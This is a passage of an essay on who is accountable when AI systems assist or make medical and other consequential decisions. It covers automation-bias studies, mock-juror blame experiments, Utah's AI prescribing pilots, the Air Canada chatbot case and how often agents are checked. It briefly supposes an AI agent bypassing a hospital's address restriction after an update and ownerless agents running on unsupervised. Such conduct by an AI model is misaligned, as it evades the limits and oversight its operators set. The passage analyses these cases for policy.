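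None of these experiments involved an owner in the full sense, someone who has to face a patient and could lose her licence. They are reasonable evidence that a reviewer checks more carefully if she expects to explain her accuracy to someone who knows the subject, but they don't show that the threat of a lawsuit has the same effect.

### Responsibility without a choice

*Don't blame me* examined how software that narrows people's options affects their sense of responsibility. Its 274 participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble, and each time had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, software greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, which left four, two or one. The software always left a correct action available in the first nine videos, but every action in the tenth ended in a crash.

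Afterwards, people with only one action felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The groups did not differ in how responsible they held the developer, and people who felt less responsible themselves did not blame it more.

The single-action group also made the best decisions, since the software had removed every wrong answer. An organisation that wanted only to prevent crashes should therefore remove the operator's choice and own the results itself. But it might be tempted to leave a second, useless option on the screen so that the operator still felt responsible, which the researchers warn against. Their participants could always reject every action, which would not have saved the drone, and they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

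The groups with two, four and six actions to choose from were also about equally accurate, so the experiment provides no evidence that feeling responsible improves decisions.

### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that operators can take the blame for failures they could barely control, and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. She took the term from the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

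One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. An indicator light in the control room went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Another instrument led them to believe that there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

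The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that the operators had turned an incident into a serious accident by turning down the cooling water. It also criticised their training, their procedures and the design of the control room. In 1977, operators at an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer had made a similar mistake without serious damage, but nobody passed a clear warning on to Three Mile Island.

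The radiologist in the head CT case sees a similar message. She may read "no bleed" as a fact about the patient, although it means only that the software's score fell below a threshold. Unlike the operators, she can look at the scan herself.

Elish chose accidents that illustrate her idea, so they show that blame can fall this way but not how often it does. They also don't show that operators are blameless. The commission thought the operators had acted wrongly, and a fair account had to include both them and the designers of their control room.

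### Liability sinks and false reassurance

Lawton, Morgan, Porter and colleagues (2024), including several of the York researchers, apply a similar idea to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. A heat sink draws heat away from an electronic component, and they argue that a clinician can draw liability away from an AI system in the same way. The software recommends a treatment, and the clinician quickly checks that it makes sense. Because the final decision is formally hers, she is the obvious person to sue, even if she had no practical way to know how the software reached its recommendation.

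They also see harm to patients. A clinician who spends the appointment checking software has less time to find out what the patient wants, which she does better than the software. A clinician whose patient comes to harm may also suffer lasting distress, which could be worse if the recommendation was never really hers.

In England, the National Health Service usually pays the damages for its hospital doctors, so a doctor there mainly faces the complaint, the investigation and the risk to her licence.

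Ben Green's objection goes further, because he thinks the reviewer's presence makes a bad system easier to adopt. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight required of them. But an agency can answer critics by pointing to its human reviewer. This gives false reassurance and lets the agency and its supplier avoid responsibility for the software. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* calls the result "procedural theater".

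More evidence now supports the first step. Physicians Practice (2026) cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than medical AI alone. Skitka's and Kupfer's results suggest that oversight can improve, but not that it becomes good.

Green would instead make an agency justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would have to be able to review and approve this justification before the agency adopted the software. His criticism applies fully to a reviewer who can only approve or reject single cases, but much less to an owner who can withdraw the software, as the University of Michigan's hospital did with its sepsis model. Still, an agency can name a powerless person as owner as easily as it can name one as reviewer, and critics may not notice that the owner lacks power.

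### How mock jurors blame radiologists

In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how people assign blame in two hypothetical malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist misses a brain bleed on a CT scan. In the other, the radiologist misses a lung cancer and the patient dies. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people judged the first case and 682 the second. Each read one of five versions and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the percentage who sided with the patient or family.

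| What the mock jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist missed the abnormality in every version. When the software flagged it, the share who sided against the radiologist rose by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. When the software missed it too, the share did not change by a statistically significant amount.

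In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says people may fall into thinking "AI is magic". That could explain part of the penalty, but some of it seems fair, because a warning on the screen gives a radiologist a reason to look again. The mock jurors did not know how many other warnings were false. When the researchers supplied that figure, the penalty disappeared in the bleed case but fell by less than half in the cancer case.

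These people read a short description and answered alone, without hearing lawyers or expert witnesses. Most malpractice claims also settle before reaching a jury. The results may still matter for settlements, because lawyers consider what a jury would do when they negotiate.

The mock jurors judged only the radiologist, but other research has compared the doctor with the other parties. It found that when AI contributes to a bad outcome, people consistently see the physician as more liable than the health care organisation, the AI vendor or the regulator, according to an opinion article in *JAMA Health Forum* described in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). The article's explanation, quoted in Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026), is that people think the human operator controls how the technology is used. This is Elish's argument, with the doctor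 as the operator. Christopher Myers, who co-wrote the article, compares the doctor's position to that of pilots expected to design their aircraft while flying it, in McCombs School of Business' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (2025).

Blame also changes what doctors do, though not always for the better. Bernstein worries about *defensive medicine*, in which doctors order scans and tests mainly to protect themselves. A radiologist who follows up every flag from a detector for fear of blame would look like a careful owner, but if half the flags are false alarms, she will send 50 of every 100 flagged patients for follow-up they do not need. Some will have another dose of radiation, and all will have a worrying wait.

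### An independent first reading

A hospital can have the radiologist record a judgement before she sees the AI's output. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* tested how jurors view this practice. Its 282 participants read about a 50-year-old patient whose head CT the software correctly flagged as abnormal. The radiologist saw no bleeding, so the patient was given a drug that can make bleeding worse. The patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag, and in the other the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it.

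Among jurors who read about the single reading, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% of those who read about the double reading. The lower figure is close to the 56.3% in the earlier study for a radiologist who had no AI, so the second reading seems to have removed most or all of the penalty. But the experiment doesn't show whether jurors were impressed by the independent judgement or just by the extra look. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may come across as passive deference to the machine. That explanation is odd because this radiologist had overruled the machine. Jurors may just have thought that one look was careless.

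The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, but the double reading protected the radiologist. It might also protect patients, since Bernstein and colleagues expect it to reduce automation bias, but the gain in accuracy is still theoretical.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) gives some reason for caution. In its experiment, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI assistance. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, while others saw them only after recording a provisional answer. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The extra step did not make them slower.

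Requiring radiologists to read a scan before they see the software's answer therefore makes them less likely to follow its advice, whether that advice is right or wrong. The rule is sensible where the radiologist is about as accurate as the software or has information it lacks, and poor where the software is clearly better. In either case, a hospital should automatically send serious disagreements to a third person, because a radiologist who has just committed to an answer may not ask for another opinion.

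### Error rates people can use

Of these remedies, telling reviewers about the software's errors has the most direct support, because it increased checking in Kupfer's experiment and a reminder of responsibility did not. It is also easy to do. But the error figure has to help reviewers, and the two figures in the mock-jury study could mislead them.

The 1% in the table is a *false omission rate*, the share of the software's "clear" results that are wrong. Knowing this rate made jurors much more sympathetic in the bleed case, presumably because they thought a bleed that such good software missed must be hard to see. However, the rate means little unless jurors also know how common bleeds are. If only 1 scan in 100 shows bleeding, software that calls every scan clear also has a false omission rate of 1%, even though it never finds a bleed.

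The *false discovery rate*, the share of flags that are false alarms, has a different weakness because it depends on the threshold, which somebody other than the radiologist usually sets. The detector in the earlier example checks 10,000 scans, 500 of which show bleeds. At the first threshold, it raises 475 correct flags and 200 false ones, so 30% of its flags are false. At the more sensitive threshold, it raises 490 correct flags and 900 false ones, so 65% are false. A radiologist who wrongly dismissed the same flag would probably get more sympathy at the second threshold, even though the scan and her mistake were identical.

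A more useful disclosure would give two figures for the hospital's own patients: the share of each type of bleed that the software finds, and the share of its flags that are false at the threshold in use. The radiologist should have both before she reads the scan, because figures that first come out at trial may help her defence but are too late to inform her decision.

The *JAMA Health Forum* article goes further and recommends that hospitals track outcomes, tell doctors where the AI has and hasn't worked, and let them practise in simulations. This puts the work on hospitals, which have the data. Its other suggestion, checklists for evaluating AI output, would put the work on doctors if hospitals gave them no extra time for it.

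### Protected time and recorded overrides

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Protected time for review only partly solves this, since a tired reviewer with time to spare may still choose the easier option.

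Double reading can take less time than it seems to. Suppose a radiologist reads 60 head scans in a night at five minutes each, which takes five hours. A second look of two minutes at every scan would add two hours. Looking again only at the six scans on which she and the software disagreed would add 12 minutes, but she would not recheck bleeds that both had missed. The software would also save her no time on the first reading, though saving time may be why the hospital bought it.

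If a court or regulator treated any scans above a safe workload as the hospital's decision, managers would have a reason to count them. A radiologist who missed a bleed on the ninetieth scan of the night could also tell investigators that the hospital had chosen to exceed the safe workload.

Recording when radiologists override AI is risky. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird says that if a radiologist disagrees with AI and turns out to be wrong, "this will be used against you". A system that stores only a radiologist's disagreements collects evidence against her, and she will probably respond by disagreeing less.

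A fuller record could protect the radiologist. Suppose she dismisses 40 of the AI's flags in a year, and later scans confirm that 38 were false alarms. A lawsuit will be about one of the other two, and the jury will see only that case unless her lawyer has a record showing that she was right 38 times out of 40. The patient can still argue that she was careless on his scan, and may be right. To build that record, the hospital should check both her agreements and her disagreements with the AI against what later happened to the patients, which would also identify any radiologist who never dismisses a flag.

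### Liability in proportion to control

Elish, Lawton and the American Medical Association all complain that parties are often held liable for more than they controlled. The obvious remedy is to make each party pay in proportion to its control, but courts would need a way to measure that control.

A hospital could test how much working conditions contributed to a missed bleed by giving the same scan to other radiologists, mixed in with their ordinary work. Suppose 20 in every 100 miss the bleed when they are unhurried and see no software output, but 70 in every 100 miss it at the end of a busy night with "no bleed" on the screen. The working conditions would then account for 50 of those 70 misses. The original radiologist might not have been negligent, since most of her colleagues would have made the same mistake in those conditions. The hospital chose the conditions and should bear most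 of the cost. It could recover some of this from the developer if the developer had hidden how often its software misses thin bleeds.

The patient should not have to wait for this calculation, and joint liability would let him claim the whole sum from the hospital first.

A more serious worry is that a radiologist who bears only a small share of the damages may take less care. The experiments on shared tasks give some reason to expect this. But the students in Skitka's simulator, who had no damages to pay, made fewer errors when they expected to have to justify their accuracy. A hospital could similarly ask each radiologist to explain a random sample of her readings to a senior colleague who has not said what he thinks of the software.

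## Who owns the decision when no human reviews each case?

A senior colleague can ask a radiologist to explain a sample of her readings because she made them. Some AI systems now make consequential decisions that take effect before anyone has looked at the case, so there is no reviewer to question. But somebody chose to let the system decide, and someone can own that choice.

### From the case to the rule

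The terms on which a system decides are a kind of rule. They set which cases it may decide, what information it needs, when it must pass a case to a person, and how often someone checks the results. The owner of the rule has the same three duties as the owner of a single decision, but they extend to every case the rule covers. She must explain what the system did in a particular case and why it decides similar cases that way. She must be able to reopen one person's case and to change the rule for everyone. She or her organisation also bears the consequences of every error the rule produces.

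Suppose an acne app asks patients whether they are pregnant. One answers "not sure", and the software treats this as a no and prescribes a cream that doctors avoid in pregnancy. A doctor reading the file might have caught the mistake for this patient. If no doctor reads it, the fault is in the rule, and correcting the rule protects every later patient.

But the same fault has already affected everyone else who gave the same answer. If the app has treated 5,000 people and 1 in 50 was unsure, the owner has to find and warn 100 patients. She can do that only if the app kept a record of each case, so these records matter even when nobody reviews them at the time.

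### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has begun to let software prescribe medicines under rules of this kind. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a regulation for a named company for up to 12 months at a time, if the regulator for that field also signs the agreement. For prescriptions, that regulator is the Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the licensing laws for doctors. Like a loan officer's mandate, the agreement has a stated task, limits and an expiry date, but a company holds it.

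Doctronic signed its agreement in October 2025. Its AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* puts the number of drugs covered at 192. The patient photographs the bottle or label. The software matches the name, looks up the latest prescription, and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor.

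Nolla Health started a year later with a harder task, issuing first prescriptions for acne. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026) describes how an adult patient fills in a questionnaire, scans her face from five angles and gets a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. The software may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it must block or refer patients who are pregnant or have severe acne.

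Both pilots reduce human review in stages.

| Stage | Nolla | Doctronic | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients | A physician approves every renewal until a group of drugs reaches 250 | The company and the physicians who approved it |
| 2 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly, up to the 500th patient | A physician reviews every renewal afterwards for the next 1,000 patients | The company, with a named physician as prescriber |
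| 3 | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month | A physician reviews 5–10% of renewals each month | The company, with a named physician who has probably not seen the case |

Nolla can move to the next stage only if its software agrees with physicians at least 95% of the time, no patient has suffered a serious adverse event, and the state approves in writing. If a severe adverse event occurs later, a physician must again review every case.

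The company is responsible at every stage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed despite its title, makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining whatever it does under the pilot. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) uses the same words for Nolla. It also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harmful outputs in its terms of service, which the state reviews before launch. Doctronic's agreement has no such ban, but State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists later changes to Doctronic's terms "to clarify liability".

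Injured patients can still sue. The companies must also either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI errors or insure themselves. Self-insurance protects patients less, because a young company that fails may leave a patient with nothing to claim.

Each company therefore looks like a reasonable owner of its rule. It can change the software, and it stands to lose money and its permission to operate. The duty to explain the software's decisions is less secure. Doctronic promised to log every decision point and make the log available for review, but its agreement exempts the software from telehealth providers' usual duty to create medical records and give patients access to them. A patient who wants to know why the software renewed a drug that harmed him might have to ask for the log, or sue for it. The slides mention better record-keeping requirements, which may have narrowed this gap.

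### Testing the rule

Doctronic's original rule let the whole pilot advance after 250 patients. Spread evenly over 192 drugs, that is little more than one patient per drug, so the software could have started renewing some drugs alone before a physician had checked any renewals of them. No review of a single case would have revealed this weakness. The office has since changed the rule so that each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group.

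It has also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes researchers' concerns about drugs that need frequent dose changes and patients whose condition can change quickly. Removing a drug from the list addresses such a concern for every future patient at once, which is an advantage of having a rule to correct.

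The early results are encouraging. Clinicians agreed with Doctronic's recommendations about as often as they agreed with each other, and the system tended to be too cautious. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first five months of data came from reviews by Doctronic's own physicians, who have an interest in the pilot's success. The state has started an independent evaluation, which should be more reliable.

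The monthly sample in the third stage does little for individual patients. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 are wrong. A physician who reads 100 at random will see one error on average, and none in about one month in three. Even when she finds an error, the patient may have been using the cream for weeks. But over a year she would see about 12 of the 120 errors, perhaps enough to notice that several involved the same answer on the questionnaire. The sample tests the rule, and Nolla should not describe it to patients as a check on their prescriptions.

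### The name on the prescription

Every prescription in the pilots carries a licensed physician's name, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells the public that this makes a practitioner accountable for every order. That is true in the first stage, because a physician has read the case and can refuse to approve it. By the third stage, the physician named on the prescription has usually not seen the case.

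Doctronic's agreement partly reflects this. The licensing division promises not to enforce certain rules, including those on unprofessional conduct, against a provider whose only role in a renewal was as its named prescriber and who did not deal directly with the patient. This is fair to her, since she could neither explain the renewal nor stop it. But the promise is hard to reconcile with the office's public assurance that licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". It also binds only the division. A patient could still sue her, so she might end up as a moral crumple zone for a decision her own regulator accepts she did not make.

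A physician could own these decisions in more than name. The office says that physicians may approve renewals through a protocol they set for the software. Whoever wrote the protocol could explain and change it, much as a head of radiology can own the reading rules. But the office does not say that the named prescriber must be the person who wrote it. If she isn't, it would be more honest to name the company as the decision-maker and the physician as the person who can reopen the case.

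Pharmacists may still look at each renewal. Doctronic has to label its renewals as coming from an AI system, and a pharmacist can refer any of them to a Doctronic physician. This helps catch an odd dose or a dangerous combination of drugs. But it doesn't make the pharmacist the owner of the decision, because she sees only the prescription, not the interview that led to it.

The state is responsible for deciding whether to allow the pilots at all. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately, and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that the pilot was safe because a physician still reviewed every renewal. That was a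 good answer for the first stage, but the board mainly objected to software renewing prescriptions without a physician, which the later stages allow. The department also pointed to the sampling and the automatic referrals. The board has since set up a working group that reviews new proposals.

The state can explain its decision and end a pilot at any time. It has less to lose than Doctronic, because the company agreed to cover any claims against the two state agencies that arise from its work. A patient who thinks the state took too great a risk would probably have to complain to legislators.

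### Air Canada's chatbot

Utah settled in advance which company would be responsible. Most organisations that let software deal with the public have no such agreement. In the best-known case of this kind, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline failed to shift responsibility onto its chatbot. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but linked to a page on the airline's website that said he could not.

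British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. It also did not accept that he should have checked one part of the website against another.

The tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answer, even though no employee had read it before Moffatt did, because the airline had chosen to answer customers with a chatbot. Li and colleagues draw the broader lesson that an institution is responsible for any standard its system states, and so has to specify who may set and revise those standards.

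The decision does not bind other courts, and a wrong fare is much easier to correct than a wrong prescription. Still, the reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to a hospital whose AI agent tells a patient to stop taking a drug, because a patient has even less chance than an airline passenger of finding out that the advice is wrong.

### The dispute between hospitals and AI companies

Doctronic runs the software it developed, so Utah did not have to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer. When a hospital uses another company's agent, responsibility has to be divided between the two. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports a warning from Brian Anderson, the head of the Coalition for Health AI, who described "a standoff" between health systems and the companies that build the most advanced models over who will control the agents and who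 will be responsible for them.

Anderson said that in most US states the health care provider is liable when an AI tool harms a patient. Hospitals are particularly afraid that an agent will act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records. He expects technology companies to accept some liability, and sees Doctronic's malpractice insurance as an early sign. He named no hospitals or contract terms, so it is hard to tell how widespread the dispute is or exactly what each side is refusing.

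With an agent, the hospital and the developer both have some control. The hospital decides which records the agent can open and what it may do without approval. The developer trains the model, can change it, and can see how it fails for other customers.

Suppose a hospital's agent emails one patient's test results to another. If the hospital let the agent email anyone without checking the address, the hospital's rule was at fault. If the hospital restricted the agent to verified addresses, but an update the developer had not disclosed let it bypass the restriction, the developer should bear most of the cost. In either case, joint liability would let the patient whose results were sent claim from the hospital first.

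The worst arrangement would be for the developer to control the agent while the hospital was liable for errors it could neither explain nor prevent. A hospital that cannot inspect an agent's record, refuse an update or switch the agent off should not use it for consequential decisions, however the contract divides the damages.

### A registry, a licence and an account

Another proposal is to sanction the AI system itself. Mingdong He argues that this doesn't require treating the system as a person. The law would give it a registry entry, a licence and an account. If it caused harm, a regulator could presumably suspend the licence or take money from the account. The system would have a stake in keeping them because it cannot act without them. Seizing its chips or its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) would not count as a sanction, because that only confiscates a resource.

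Because model weights can be copied, a thousand clinics might run the same model. If one clinic's copy harms a patient, it is unclear which system the regulator should punish. Mingdong He proposes attaching identity to the registry entry and the authorised operating unit, so that a regulator could suspend one clinic's system without stopping the rest. Mingdong He concedes that this approach reaches its limit when records show what happened but cannot yet be used to attribute it to a particular unit.

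With a registry like this, a patient could find out which version of Nolla's software had prescribed his cream, and he could be paid from an account without anyone first working out which engineer had made the mistake.

But somebody has to fund the account. If Nolla must refill it after each claim, Nolla bears the loss and the account is a form of insurance. Otherwise, the account limits what Nolla can lose. If its software did $2 million of harm and the account held $100,000, Nolla would lose only the $100,000. Nolla might also abandon a suspended entry and register the same weights again under a new one. To meet Mingdong He's own requirements of identity and non-avoidability, the registry would have to track the company behind each entry, which is the party a patient would want to pursue anyway.

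The proposal also doesn't cover an owner's other two duties, which are to explain the decision to the patient who was harmed and to reopen his case. Suspending a licence only protects future patients. The registry and the account would therefore work better alongside a responsible company than in place of one.

Utah is considering a related approach, modelled on a physician's licence. It is one of four long-term options in the state's slides for the medical board. An AI system would go through federally evaluated training and then a "digital residency" under state monitoring, and the licensing division would supervise it afterwards. This might be a good way to test competence, but the state would still need to decide who loses what when it revokes the licence.

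### Arresting software like a ship

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) are willing to use the word "person" for AI systems. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an AI system could be subject to sanctions without having a vote or being conscious. They ask which duties it would be useful to give an AI system, not what it really is.

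Their model comes from maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself. If the owner does not defend the claim, the court can sell the ship and pay the injured party from the proceeds. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its software. They have in mind, for example, an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner has died. If it then harms someone, there would be no responsible person to find.

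Arresting a ship works because the ship is valuable and can be in only one place. An owner who wants it back has to appear and answer the claim. Software may be copied elsewhere before a court can act, and seizing an agent with an empty account would get its victims nothing.

Ownerless agents are a real problem, but lawmakers can largely prevent it for consequential decisions. Each of Utah's agreements covers one named company, one product and one set of tasks, and the permission ends if the company stops meeting the terms. If every jurisdiction required similar agreements, personhood for agents would be useful mainly against those already operating illegally, which would be the hardest to arrest.

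### How often should a person check?

Whoever owns a rule has to decide how often somebody checks the system. Li and colleagues give a formula for long tasks in which each step builds on the last. Let *p* be the chance that a step is right, given that all the earlier ones were. A run of *L* steps is then entirely right with a probability of at least *p* to the power of *L*. The owner chooses a target, which is the lowest acceptable chance that the whole run is right when the next check comes. The longest run that meets the target is

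*L*\* = the integer part of ln(target) / ln(*p*).

If each step is 95% reliable and the target is 50%, the division gives 13.5, so a check should come after at most 13 steps. The chance that all 13 are right is 51%, and a fourteenth step would lower it to 49%. If each step is 99.9% reliable and the target is 95%, the system can take 51 steps between checks.

The formula assumes that each run starts from a correct state and that *p* holds for every step, including the difficult ones, so someone must already have measured *p* on similar work. It doesn't assume that the steps are independent. Li and colleagues also want a check before any action that cannot be undone, whatever the formula gives.

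A check may also fail, so the quality of checking can matter as much as the spacing. In their example, a 100-step task has eight checks, one every 13 steps. If each check corrects a wrong state 99% of the time, the chance that at least one leaves an error behind is at most 3.8%. But if tired or trusting reviewers correct only 80% of wrong states, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 56%.

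The same 99% assumption is harder to believe for a single check at the end of the 100 steps. It would put the risk of failure at no more than 1%, which looks better than eight checks, but by then the chance that the run contains an error could be as high as 99.4%. A reviewer is unlikely to correct a hundred steps as reliably as thirteen, and she could not take back a message the agent sent at step 20.

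The formula applies within one task and does not determine how many patients' cases to sample. A misread label can spoil every later step of one renewal, but it doesn't make the next patient's renewal wrong. If a renewal took 12 steps and each was 99.9% reliable, at least 98.8% of renewals would be right without any checks between steps. Up to 12 in every 1,000 could still be wrong, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable for a blood-pressure drug.

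Li and colleagues treat who signs off and how often to check as separate questions. The formula gives 13 steps whether the checker is a physician, a junior employee or another program, and whether or not the checker has the power to stop the task. It also doesn't set the target. Choosing 50% means accepting that nearly half of all runs may contain an error by the time anyone looks. If a company chose that target and a physician carried out every check carefully and on time, the company rather than the physician would own the harm done between checks, because the company had decided how much of that risk patients should bear.
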